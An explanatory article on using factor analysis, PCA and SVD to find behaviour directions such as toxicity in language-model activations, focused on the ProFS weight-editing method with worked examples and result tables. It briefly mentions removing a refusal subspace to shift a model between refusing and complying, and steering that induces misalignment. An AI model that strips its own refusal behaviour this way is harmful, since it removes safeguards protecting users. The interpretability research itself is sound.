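# Factor analysis for finding behavioural directions in neural networks

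## What does factor analysis assume about a network's activations?

Factor analysis is a statistical method for explaining why many measured variables rise and fall together. It assumes that a few hidden variables, called factors, influence all of them, and that the remaining variation is noise specific to each variable. Psychologists developed the method for test scores. Machine learning researchers now apply it, or similar methods, to a neural network's activations, hoping that one of the factors corresponds to a behaviour such as toxicity (insulting or abusive text). If one does, the same calculation gives a direction along which they can push the network towards or away from that behaviour.

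### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old ones. An *activation* is the vector of length D that the network computes at one layer for one token or one input.

Most current language models are transformers, whose layers share a running vector called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it through a linear projection and adds its result back in, so the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything earlier layers wrote. The stream's dimension, D, is in the hundreds for small models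 and can reach the tens of thousands for large ones.

The layers come in blocks of two. An attention layer moves information from one token's stream to another's, and then an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately, using two weight matrices. The first matrix maps the stream to a longer list of numbers, the neurons, of which there are typically four times D, and a simple nonlinear function then acts on each neuron alone. The second matrix maps the neurons back to the stream. On one common reading, the first matrix detects patterns and the second holds the concepts that each pattern calls up. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, adopt this reading, and it is why they edit the second matrix when they want to make a model less toxic. (DPO, direct preference optimisation, is a way of training a model on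 pairs of better and worse answers.)

To apply factor analysis, a researcher picks a layer, runs N texts through the model and keeps one activation vector, with D coordinates, per text. These vectors form a table with N rows and D columns. The table is like one of pupils' examination scores, with texts in place of pupils and coordinates in place of examinations.

### Concepts as directions

Factor analysis is a linear method, so raising a factor by one unit adds the same vector to the activation, whatever the activation was before. A factor can therefore capture a concept only if the network encodes that concept roughly linearly, along a *direction* (a unit vector in activation space) or within a subspace spanned by a few directions. The claim that networks encode concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis.

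*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature that a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak form, in which some are. One of the better pieces of evidence it reviews comes from a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to the model's activations were only 62–75% accurate at predicting whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% accurate at predicting whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The activations therefore encoded the board linearly, but by whose piece was on each square instead of by colour, the description researchers tried first.

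Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a spiral, which contradicts the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but grants that a direction is a useful approximation for many concepts. The circle is a less serious problem than it looks, because it lies in a plane, and a plane is a linear subspace. As Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, linearity does not require a feature to be one-dimensional. A factor model fitted to the circle would find the right plane, but it would wrongly predict that points are densest at the centre, where there are none.

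The weak form of the hypothesis is harder to refute, which Lee and colleagues treat as a defect. Each success covers one feature, in one model, on one dataset, and a large share of the papers they reviewed assume the hypothesis to justify a linear tool. Factor analysis of activations is one such tool. It assumes linearity, and a good result for sentiment in one model is weak evidence that the method will work for toxicity in another.

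### The factor model

The model says that an activation x arises as

x = m + Lz + e.

Here m is the mean activation. The vector z holds the values of k factors, with k much smaller than D, and each factor follows a standard normal distribution (mean zero, variance one) independently of the others. The *loading matrix* L has D rows and k columns, and each column gives the change in every coordinate when the corresponding factor rises by one unit. The noise e is also normal and is independent of z. Its covariance Ψ (the *noise covariance*) is diagonal, so each coordinate has its own noise variance and the noise is independent across coordinates.

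These assumptions fix the covariance matrix C of the activations. Subtract the mean, multiply the result by its own transpose and take the average:

C = E[(Lz + e)(Lz + e)ᵀ] = L E[zzᵀ] Lᵀ + E[eeᵀ] = LLᵀ + Ψ.

The cross terms are zero because z and e are independent with mean zero, and E[zzᵀ] is the identity matrix because the factors are uncorrelated with variance one. Ψ is diagonal, so the factors alone account for every covariance between two different coordinates. Each coordinate's variance is the sum of its squared loadings plus its noise variance.

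Ψ is restricted to be diagonal. If it could be any covariance matrix, a model with no factors would fit perfectly, with Ψ equal to C. The textbook chapter *Factor analysis and principal-components analysis* gives this kind of freedom as the reason for the restriction. The restriction also reduces the number of free parameters. For D = 4,096, an unrestricted covariance matrix has about 8.4 million, and a model with ten factors has about 45,000.

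Given a fitted model, one usually wants to know how strongly each factor is present in a particular activation. The best estimate is the posterior mean, the average value of z among all the cases that could have produced x:

ẑ = (I + LᵀΨ⁻¹L)⁻¹ LᵀΨ⁻¹ (x − m).

The formula gives each coordinate a weight that grows with its loading and falls with its noise variance, adds up the weighted coordinates, and shrinks the total towards zero because most factor values are small. With several factors, the bracket also corrects for overlap between their loadings. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using thousands of local factor models instead of one global model.

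The formula involves two different vectors for each factor, which are easy to confuse in code because both are arrays of length D. Adding a multiple of the factor's column of L pushes an activation along the factor, while reading the factor off an activation uses weights proportional to Ψ⁻¹L. These weights generally point in a different direction from the column because they discount noisy coordinates. A vector that detects a behaviour well is therefore not necessarily a good vector to add. Yao and colleagues make the same distinction between a displacement and a linear readout, and show that the two transform differently when the coordinates change.

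### Recovering a factor from covariances

Take four coordinates and one factor, with loadings (1, 1, 1, 0) and noise variances (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4). The factor moves the first three coordinates equally. The fourth is pure noise, and loud. The covariance matrix is

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

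Suppose that a researcher has only this table. Under a one-factor model c₁₂ = l₁l₂, c₁₃ = l₁l₃ and c₂₃ = l₂l₃, so

l₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃ = (1 × 1) / 1 = 1.

The first loading is 1, and the first noise variance is the rest of that coordinate's variance, 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The same calculation applies to the second and third coordinates. Since c₁₄ = l₁l₄ = 0, the fourth loading is zero and all of the fourth coordinate's variance is noise. The posterior mean ẑ is therefore 2/7 of the sum of the first three centred coordinates. An activation that deviates from the mean by (1, 1, 1, 5) has ẑ = 6/7, and the 5 does not affect the result.

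Charles Spearman reasoned in much the same way about schoolchildren in 1904. At a preparatory school, he measured the correlations among boys' standing in Classics, French, English and mathematics, their musical ability, and their skill at telling two tones apart. The correlations fell in a nearly perfect gradient from 0.83 (Classics with French) to 0.40 (tones with music). Spearman concluded that the correlations between dissimilar subjects were "wholly due" to one common function, which he called general intelligence.

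If one factor explained all the correlations in Spearman's table, the formula above would give the same squared loading for Classics whichever two other subjects were used. The ten possible pairs give values from 0.84 to 1.04. These are fairly consistent for raw correlations, though a squared loading above 1 is impossible because a standardised score has a variance of 1. Spearman also found a case where the noise assumption fails. Two Latin papers had something in common that they did not share with two French papers, so the parts of the scores that the general factor did not explain were correlated between similar tests. L. L. Thurstone extended the method to several factors in the 1930s, which raised the problem of how to choose their axes.

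### PCA, probabilistic PCA and the SVD

People most often confuse factor analysis with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of C, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. PCA has no noise term. Tipping and Bishop wrote in *Probabilistic principal component analysis* (1999) that PCA, unlike factor analysis, "effectively treats covariance and variance identically".

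In the four-coordinate example, the signal direction (1, 1, 1, 0)/√3 has variance 3.5, and the fourth coordinate, which is pure noise, has variance 4. PCA's first direction is therefore the fourth coordinate, and its second is the signal. A researcher who kept two directions would have the signal, but an edit that removed both would also delete the fourth coordinate unnecessarily.

Probabilistic PCA is factor analysis with the added restriction that the noise variance σ² is the same in every direction. Tipping and Bishop proved that the best fit then has a closed form, in which the loadings are the top k eigenvectors of C, suitably scaled, and σ² is the average of the remaining eigenvalues. General factor analysis has no such formula and needs an iterative algorithm.

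Adding a noise term alone does not fix the example. With one factor, σ² is the average of 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which is 1.5, and the factor loads only on the fourth coordinate, with a loading of √2.5. The fitted covariance matrix has 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 4 on its diagonal. It reproduces all four variances exactly but sets every covariance to zero, although the covariances were the only evidence of a factor.

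Most researchers get their directions from a *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which factors a matrix A with N rows and D columns as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are orthogonal directions in activation space, and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ rank them by how much of A each explains. The number of directions kept, k, is the *rank*. When each column of A averages to zero, the columns of V are PCA's directions, and the squared singular values divided by N are PCA's variances. An SVD therefore gives no more information about noise than PCA does.

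Many papers on language models invoke factor analysis and then compute an SVD. Uppaal and colleagues, for example, describe their method as "grounded on theory from factor analysis" and write down a factor model, in which an activation is the sum of a toxic component, a context component, a multiple of the average activation and noise. They then compute an SVD of the differences between toxic and non-toxic activations and keep the top k directions, without estimating a noise variance for each coordinate. They justify this by observing that, once the average direction has been projected out, the top k directions would span the toxic subspace exactly if there were no noise, and that with noise the SVD should still come close.

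That seems reasonable to the extent that the noise is small compared with the signal or about equal in all directions. Otherwise, the SVD can fail as PCA did above, and more data won't help, because the covariances in that example were already exact. So a paper with "factor analysis" in its title or abstract may use a method that doesn't separate shared variation from noise.

### Which coordinates?

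PCA has one advantage that matters for neural networks. As Tipping and Bishop note, its results rotate with the data when the coordinate axes are rotated. Factor analysis lacks this property, but it adapts when individual coordinates are rescaled. If we halve the fourth coordinate of the example, its variance falls to 1. PCA now finds the signal first, while the answer from factor analysis doesn't change. If we instead rotate the original third and fourth coordinates into each other by 45 degrees, their noise becomes correlated. The loadings that fit the other covariances imply a covariance of −0.5 between the two new coordinates, but the true covariance is 1.25, so no one-factor model with diagonal noise fits.

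Diagonal noise is an awkward assumption for the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that every layer reads from and writes to the stream through its own matrices, so one could rotate the stream, and rotate all those matrices to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Diagonal noise could therefore hold in one version of a network and fail in another that computes the same function. Under Yao and colleagues' rule, a quantity that changes when a network is rewritten in this way is a property of the parameters, not of the function the model computes. The rule also partly applies to PCA, because ranking directions by variance requires a way of measuring length, whereas taking the difference between two group means does not.

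Trained networks are less symmetrical than the theory predicts. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated reports that certain coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In a model with 200 million parameters, a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates out of 1,280. The outliers disappeared from the residual stream when they trained the model with a random rotation between the stream and the layers, and the model performed just as well. They tentatively attribute the outliers to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size for each coordinate separately.

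This finding only partly supports using factor analysis. Coordinates on such different scales are unlikely to have equal noise, and to the extent that the outliers vary from text to text, they are real examples of the fourth coordinate. But the finding gives no reason to think that the leftover variation is independent across coordinates, and if several outliers vary together, factor analysis will report them as a factor.

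The diagonal assumption is more natural for the neurons inside an MLP layer, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and so fixes the axes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions). Individual neurons may therefore mean something. This doesn't show that their noise is independent, which a researcher could check by looking at the covariances that remain after the fit.

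The assumption of normality matters less. The formula C = LLᵀ + Ψ needs only the stated means and covariances, though the usual fitting procedure assumes normality, as does interpreting ẑ as an exact posterior mean. In a finite sample, a few texts with extreme activations may still dominate the estimated covariance.

### What unlimited data would settle

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely under the stated assumptions. This fails when two versions of the model give the quantity different values but predict the same data.

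The covariance matrix C may not determine several things a researcher would like to know. One is the split between signal and noise. If two coordinates each have variance 1.5 and their covariance is 1, loadings of (1, 1) fit perfectly, but so do loadings of about (1.2, 0.83) with different noise variances. Another is the rank. In the four-coordinate example, adding a second factor that moves only the fourth coordinate and cutting that coordinate's noise variance from 4 to 3 leaves C unchanged. When there are two or more factors, C doesn't determine the axes within their subspace, because rotating the factors doesn't change LLᵀ. C never determines a factor's sign. Loadings of (−1, −1, −1, 0) fit the example as well as the originals, so the fit alone doesn't show which end of a direction is the toxic one. C also doesn't determine what a factor means. If insults and swear words always rise together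 in the texts, C will be the same whether the network is tracking hostility or vocabulary.

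## How do paired examples isolate the directions of a behaviour?

If a researcher fits a factor model to the activations of assorted texts, the largest factors will probably reflect topic and writing style, because texts differ mainly in these ways. A behaviour such as toxicity may be a small factor among many, or may have no factor of its own. Researchers usually avoid this problem by using *contrast pairs*, which are pairs of texts meant to differ only in whether they show the behaviour. Subtracting one text's activation from the other's should cancel whatever the two texts share.

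Uppaal and colleagues turned this idea into a factor model and an editing method, ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces). Their dataset pairs each non-toxic text, taken from Wikipedia, with a toxic counterpart written by a language model pushed towards abusive output.

### A factor model for pairs

The model describes the activations of the toxic text (+) and the non-toxic text (−) in pair i as

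xᵢ⁺ = aᵢ⁺μ + Bfᵢ + cᵢ + uᵢ⁺

xᵢ⁻ = aᵢ⁻μ + cᵢ + uᵢ⁻.

Here μ is the average activation of the corpus, and aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the amounts of it in each text. B is a loading matrix whose k columns span the toxic subspace, and fᵢ holds the values of the k toxic factors. The *context component* cᵢ reflects topic and wording, and both texts share it. It is a loading matrix times some context factors, but the method doesn't need to estimate them. The last term is noise.

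This differs from the basic factor model in two ways. The mean is multiplied by a number that varies from text to text, so it acts like another factor. The toxic factors also don't have to average zero, which makes sense because toxic texts should contain more toxicity than their partners.

Subtraction gives

xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻ = (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)μ + Bfᵢ + (uᵢ⁺ − uᵢ⁻).

Subtracting one text of the pair from the other cancels the context completely, however large it is and however many factors it has. The mean cancels only if the two multipliers are equal. The noise doesn't cancel, and if it is independent in the two texts, its variance doubles. A "non-toxic" text that is slightly toxic does little harm, because the subtraction then leaves B times the difference in factor values, and this vector lies in the same subspace.

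To get rid of the remainder, Uppaal and colleagues multiply each difference by P = I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖², which deletes the part of a vector that lies along μ and keeps the rest. This leaves

PBfᵢ + P(uᵢ⁺ − uᵢ⁻).

P also deletes any part of the toxic directions that lies along μ, so the method can at best recover the span of PB. They accept this loss because the mean direction matters for ordinary language, and when they skipped the step, their edited model wrote nonsense. Using one μ for both toxic and non-toxic text also seems safe in GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters, because the average activations for the two pointed in almost the same direction.

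### From pairs to a subspace

The estimation has three steps, which ProFS repeats at every layer it edits:

1. Record one activation for each text and subtract within pairs. The results are the rows of the *difference matrix* T⁰, which has N rows and D columns.
2. Compute μ as the average of the non-toxic activations and remove its direction from every row, so that T = T⁰P.
3. Compute the SVD T = UΣVᵀ and keep the first k columns of V, the top right singular vectors. Their span is the estimated toxic subspace.

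The rank k was 2 for GPT-2 medium and 10 for the larger models. Even without noise, the k directions span PB only if the toxic factors vary in k independent ways across the pairs. If every toxic text mixed insults and obscenities in the same proportion, the pairs would reveal only one direction, even if the network had two.

To see what the directions might mean, Uppaal and colleagues compared them with the model's output embeddings, the vectors that GPT-2 uses to score each possible next token. The tokens whose embeddings have the largest dot product with a direction are the ones it promotes most. At layer 14, with 500 samples, they found:

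| Direction | Highest-scoring tokens | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean μ | comma, "and", "the" | frequent tokens |
| 1st singular vector | obscenities and sexual insults | toxic |
| 2nd singular vector | "damn", "really", "kinda", "stupid" | toxic |
| 3rd singular vector | "disclaimer", "Opinion", "Statement" | topic |
| 4th singular vector | "nation", "globalization", "continent", "empire" | topic |

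A second sample of 500 gave the same pattern. At layer 16 they counted three toxic directions, though the top tokens of the third included "nearby" and "adjoining" as well as sexual terms. The count therefore depends on the layer and, to some extent, on who interprets the tokens.

The topic directions conflict with the model's assumption that both texts in a pair share their context. If they did, the subtraction would remove every topic, and the directions after the toxic ones would be noise, with no common theme among their tokens. The pairs must therefore differ in topic as well as toxicity. In one pair, for example, both texts open with a television advertisement, but one goes on to discuss Donald Trump Jr. and the other Snoop Dogg. The second direction may also partly reflect informality, since "really" and "kinda" are casual words and the non-toxic texts come from an encyclopaedia.

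### A worked example

Take three pairs of activations with three coordinates each:

| Pair | Toxic | Non-toxic | Difference | After removing the mean direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2, 1) | (4, 0, 1) | (1, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 1, −3) | (5, 0, −3) | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (6, 3, 2) | (4, 0, 2) | (2, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |

The third coordinate is context. It varies more than the others, but it is the same within each pair, so it cancels in the differences. The non-toxic activations average (13/3, 0, 0), so the mean direction is axis 1. Removing that direction from the differences leaves 2, 1 and 3 on axis 2. The matrix T has a single non-zero singular value, √(4 + 1 + 9) = √14, and its right singular vector is axis 2.

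Leaving out a step of the procedure changes the direction we find. Ordinary PCA on the six activations, without subtracting within pairs, gives a first direction of about (0.11, 0.24, 0.96), which is mostly context. If we subtract within pairs but don't remove the mean direction, the top singular vector is about (0.50, 0.86, 0), which is tilted 30 degrees towards the mean.

It also matters that each toxic text is paired with the right non-toxic one. Suppose we match the first toxic text with the second non-toxic one, the second with the third, and the third with the first. The cleaned differences become (0, 2, 4), (0, 1, −5) and (0, 3, 1), and the top direction is about (0, 0.20, 0.98), which mostly reflects context again.

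### Swapped labels

Suppose that someone labels a pair the wrong way round, calling the toxic text non-toxic. Its row tᵢ in the difference matrix becomes −tᵢ. The right singular vectors of T are the eigenvectors of

TᵀT = t₁t₁ᵀ + t₂t₂ᵀ + … + tₙtₙᵀ,

and (−tᵢ)(−tᵢ)ᵀ = tᵢtᵢᵀ. The sum doesn't change, so neither do the singular values or the right singular vectors, however many pairs have swapped labels.

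Swapping the labels in a pair does change the average difference. If we swap pair 2 of the example, the cleaned differences are 2, −1 and 3. The sum of squares is still 14, but the average falls from 2 to 4/3. Swapping a random fraction p of the pairs multiplies the average by 1 − 2p in expectation, so the expected average is zero when half the pairs are mislabelled.

This proof holds μ fixed, as does the proof by Uppaal and colleagues, but their algorithm computes μ from the texts labelled non-toxic. Swapping pair 2 puts a toxic activation in that group, which moves the mean to (4, 1/3, 0) and tilts the recovered direction by about 5 degrees. Averaging over all the texts would make the invariance exact, but μ would then contain half of the average toxic component, and removing μ would delete some of the signal. In GPT-2 the choice should matter little, because the toxic and non-toxic means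 are nearly parallel.

The experiments agree with the theory. The original GPT-2 scored 48.0% for toxicity. The edited model scored 26.8% with correct labels and 28.2% with half the labels swapped, a rise about as large as the spread between runs. For DPO, the training method used for comparison, swapping half the labels raised the score from 37.6% to 51.4%, which is higher than the original model's.

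This makes the method robust to one kind of labelling error. A second kind is a pair in which neither text is toxic, or in which the texts differ in topic. Such a pair adds a row that has nothing to do with toxicity, and changing the row's sign doesn't fix that. Uppaal and colleagues note that some of the texts labelled toxic in their data aren't toxic, yet they still got a large reduction in toxicity, so the method also tolerates some errors of this second kind.

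Because swapping every label gives the same result, the labels don't determine the sign of a singular vector v, which is as arbitrary as that of any other factor. This doesn't affect methods that remove the direction, because they use only the product vvᵀ, which is the same for v and −v. But the sign matters when reading a direction through the vocabulary, since reversing it brings the lowest-scoring tokens to the top. It also matters for steering, where adding the vector with the wrong sign would make the model more toxic.

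### Why not subtract the average difference?

Uppaal and colleagues call the removal of μ "centering", which invites confusion with the centring in ordinary PCA. PCA would subtract the average *difference* from every row of T. ProFS doesn't, and for good reason. For any direction v,

average of (v·tᵢ)² = (average of v·tᵢ)² + variance of v·tᵢ.

The SVD of the uncentred matrix ranks directions by the sum of the squared average and the variance, whereas PCA ranks them by the variance alone. On axis 2 of the example, the squared average contributes 4 of the total 14/3 and the variance contributes 2/3, so centring would discard six-sevenths of the signal on that axis.

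PCA would still recover axis 2 there, because nothing else varies. But suppose the pairs also differ on axis 3, by 2, −1 and −1. These differences average zero, so they have no consistent relation to toxicity. Without centring, axis 2 comes first, because its sum of squares is 14 and axis 3's is 6. Centring reduces axis 2's sum to 2 and leaves axis 3's at 6, so axis 3 comes first. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) points out the extreme case, in which the behaviour adds exactly the same vector to every activation. Although this is the easiest case, PCA with centring has no first direction to return, because the differences have no variance.

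Some researchers centre the differences anyway, by subtracting their average. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) does this so that its directions reflect covariance instead of a constant offset, and *HeadEdit* (2026) does it before its SVD. The resulting directions are those along which the difference varies from pair to pair. They can still include the behaviour, because some pairs show it more strongly than others. When Sharma and colleagues removed the subspace for one category of refusal, they reliably changed the model's preference between refusing and complying in that category.

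Another option is to reverse some of the differences before running PCA, so that their average is small and centring removes little. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which popularised PCA on differences for language models, alternates the signs from one pair to the next when it studies functions such as honesty. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reverses half of the differences between quick and slow solutions to the same mathematics problems. Adding the resulting vector shortened the models' reasoning, and subtracting it lengthened it. In the worked example, reversing pair 2 raises the sum of squares left after centring from 2 to about 8.7, out of 14.

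In an earlier paper, *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021) looked for a toxic subspace in BERT, a language model that reads text but doesn't write it. They adapted a method for gender bias that used pairs such as "she was a doctor" and "he was a doctor". Toxic words have no such counterparts, so Wang and colleagues created pairs by masking words in each toxic sentence until a classifier no longer classified it as toxic. They then ran PCA on the differences in both orders, toxic minus masked and masked minus toxic. The mean of this combined set is exactly zero, so centring has no effect. If the rows of T are the toxic-minus-masked differences, the combined set's matrix of squares and products is 2TᵀT, and PCA therefore gives the right singular vectors of T.

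Wang and colleagues used a heuristic to separate the directions they believed explained toxicity from those they believed explained non-toxicity. No direction can belong to only one order of subtraction, by the argument about signs, but the heuristic was still useful because it favours directions on which toxic sentences have a large component and masked ones a small component. They selected seven directions to remove. A classifier flagged 834 of 1,000 toxic comments from the Civil Comments dataset before the removal and none afterwards. Removing a subspace estimated from Wikipedia comments instead reduced the number to 3. I would not read too much into these figures, since the classifier had learned from unedited activations, and a new one trained on the edited activations might have found toxicity elsewhere.

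### Difference of means or PCA?

Most steering work uses the *difference of means*, which is simpler than an SVD. It is the average activation on texts that show the behaviour minus the average on texts that don't. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a physics paper that borrows the technique, calls it the most common way to build a steering vector for a language model.

*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) notes that, for matched pairs, the difference of means equals the average of the paired differences. It therefore doesn't depend on how the examples are paired. In the worked example it is (2/3, 2, 0), both with the correct partners and with the shuffled ones for which the SVD gave a misleading result. The first coordinate is nonzero because the difference of means keeps the remainder of μ unless one projects it out. Pairing helps the difference of means only by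 ensuring that the two groups contain the same mix of topics, whereas the SVD requires the topic to cancel within every pair.

The difference of means also gives only one direction, however many toxic factors there are. Comparing more than two groups can give more. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studies mathematics problems in eleven languages, whose eleven averages can differ along at most ten directions. The paper compares these directions with those found by subtracting each problem's average across its translations. It describes the first kind as a stable offset and the second as a recurring movement within problems. An SVD of paired differences can find several directions from just two groups, but only if the differences vary from pair to pair.

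Im and Li argue for the difference of means. They prove that it is the vector v that minimises the average squared distance between xᵢ⁻ + v and xᵢ⁺. This follows because the mean minimises squared error, but moving an activation close to its partner doesn't guarantee the behaviour. They also tested the method by steering a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, and the difference of means beat PCA on differences every time. For refusal, adding the difference of means made the model choose the matching answer 90% of the time, and subtracting it reduced this to 20%.

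The PCA vector gave 64% in both directions, which suggests that it did almost nothing. It may have pointed the wrong way, since Im and Li's plots for one behaviour show the two groups separating nearly at right angles to it. Its length may also have mattered, because Im and Li scaled it to length one and multiplied it by at most 3, while the difference of means kept its natural length. Their comparison used centred PCA, so it provides little evidence about an uncentred SVD.

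Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering library EasySteer, found more mixed results when they compared the methods on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. With Llama-3.1-8B, PCA raised multiple-choice accuracy from 50.6% to 62.7%, while the difference of means raised it only to 56.8%. With a smaller Qwen model, the difference of means did slightly better, at 60.1% against 59.2% for PCA.

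EasySteer offers two versions of PCA for pairs. "Diff PCA" applies PCA to the differences between paired activations, and so discards their average difference if the routine centres its input, as PCA normally does. "Center PCA" subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both of its activations. This leaves half the difference and its negative, so it gives the same directions as Wang and colleagues' pooled set and as the uncentred SVD. The two versions can therefore return quite different vectors.

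Neither version determines the sign of v, so EasySteer uses the labels to set it. It projects all the activations onto v and reverses v if the positive examples have a lower average than the negative ones. In the worked example, if the SVD returned (0, −1, 0), the toxic texts would average −2 and the non-toxic ones 0, so EasySteer would reverse it. For pairs, this is equivalent to checking whether v has a positive dot product with the average difference, which is the test in *SLAM* (2026), a method for watermarking text. The sign matters even more when adding several directions, since two useful directions with opposite signs can work against each other. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) therefore aligns the signs before combining its leading directions. It then scales the result to the length of the difference of means, which also makes its comparison fairer than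 Im and Li's.

Unlike the SVD, the sign rule depends on the labels, but only for one binary choice per direction. With pair 2 swapped, the average on axis 2 is still 4/3, so the sign is correct. If half the labels are wrong, the choice of sign is close to random. For a direction like axis 3 in the modified example, the differences of 2, −1 and −1 average zero, so neither end is the toxic one even when every label is correct.

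## What happens when those directions are removed from the weights?

Having estimated a toxic subspace, Uppaal and colleagues delete it from the model's weights. If v₁, …, vₖ are the estimated directions, the matrix

P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vₖvₖᵀ

projects any activation onto the subspace. (From here on, P means this matrix, not the one that removed the mean direction.) Rotating the axes within the subspace doesn't change P.

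### The edit

Let W be the second matrix of an MLP layer, which maps a vector h of neuron values to the output Wh. ProFS replaces W with (I − P)W. Since (I − P)(Wh) equals ((I − P)W)h, changing the matrix once has the same effect as deleting the toxic component from the layer's output at every token. The new matrix is the same size as the old one, so the edited model needs no extra computation when it runs, whereas a steering vector has to be added at every token.

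In a small example, the stream has three coordinates, the toxic direction lies along axis 2, and the MLP has two neurons. Each column of W is the vector that one neuron adds to the stream when its value is 1. The edit changes the columns from (1, 3, 2) and (2, −1, 0) to (1, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 0). For neuron values of (1, 2), the layer's output changes from (5, 1, 2) to (5, 0, 2). For (0, 2), it changes from (4, −2, 0) to (4, 0, 0). In the second case, the layer was pushing the stream away from toxicity, and the edit removes that push too.

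The edit only stops each edited MLP layer from writing to the residual stream along the toxic directions estimated for that layer. The token embeddings, the attention layers and the unedited MLP layers can still write along them. Because ProFS estimates a separate subspace for each layer, one edited layer may also still write along a direction that the edit removed from another.

### Results on GPT-2

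For their main experiment, Uppaal and colleagues edited GPT-2 medium using 500 pairs. They then gave it the hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web, and scored its continuations with an automatic classifier called Detoxify. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text to check whether the edit had made the model less fluent. Toxicity fell from 48.0% to 26.8%, while perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.5. DPO with 2,000 pairs reduced toxicity about half as much, to 36.4%, but barely changed perplexity.

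The edit was also much faster than DPO. With 500 pairs, it took 16 seconds on one graphics processor, while DPO took 187 seconds. With only 50 pairs, the edit lowered toxicity to 30.6%, whereas DPO left it at 47.4%.

The perplexity test is probably lenient. The non-toxic half of each pair came from the same Wikipedia dataset, so the edit removes whatever distinguishes coarse, informal text from an encyclopaedia. I expect damage to appear in dialogue or forum posts before it appears in Wikipedia articles.

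DExperts, which adjusts each next-token choice using two additional models, reduced toxicity further than ProFS, to 13.9%. But its text was less fluent, with a perplexity of 26.4 under a larger GPT-2 model, compared with 19.0 for ProFS and 18.5 for the original model. Toxification Reversal had a toxicity score of 27.9%, close to that of ProFS, but it runs the model twice for each output.

Skipping the step that protects the mean direction gives a much lower toxicity score, 9.9%, but a perplexity of 94.9. The model then continues "The quick brown fox" with "urchin (Phacronictes alb". One of the three samples that Uppaal and colleagues print from this model still opens with an obscenity, so the score seems to be low mostly because the text is nonsense.

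Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, ran into the same problem with a different weight edit. Toxicity scores mean little once a model stops writing coherent text. At their strongest setting, a small Llama model's perplexity rose from 22 to 9,297, while the share of its outputs that a safety classifier flagged fell from 39.8% to zero. When a small Gemma model collapsed in a similar way, the flagged share rose by 21 percentage points.

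The choice of layers matters a great deal:

| Layers edited in GPT-2 medium | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 29.7 |
| 1–10 | 74.6 | 38.4 |
| 5–15 | 44.8 | 30.1 |
| 10–20 | 32.0 | 30.4 |
| 15–24 | 26.8 | 32.5 |
| 1–24 | 49.8 | 46.3 |

The main result comes from editing layers 15–24, although the paper's main text gives layer 11 as the starting point. Editing layers 10–20 is arguably as good a choice, since it raises perplexity less.

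In the row for layers 1–10, removing the "toxic" directions made the model much more toxic. Uppaal and colleagues explain that early layers handle shallower features of the text, but that would explain an edit that has no effect, not one that increases toxicity. The directions found there may have little to do with toxicity, or the edit may have removed outputs that were keeping toxicity down. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

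### Larger models and other preferences

The results on larger models were more mixed. The table gives toxicity in per cent, with perplexity in brackets:

| Model | Original | DPO, 2,000 pairs | ProFS, 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.5 (7.5) | 36.4 (7.5) | 30.4 (8.0) |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.5 (8.2) | 24.0 (8.4) | 26.0 (8.8) |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5 (14.7) | 45.3 (14.4) | 43.5 (13.8) |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3 (13.2) | 43.7 (14.0) | 37.4 (14.5) |

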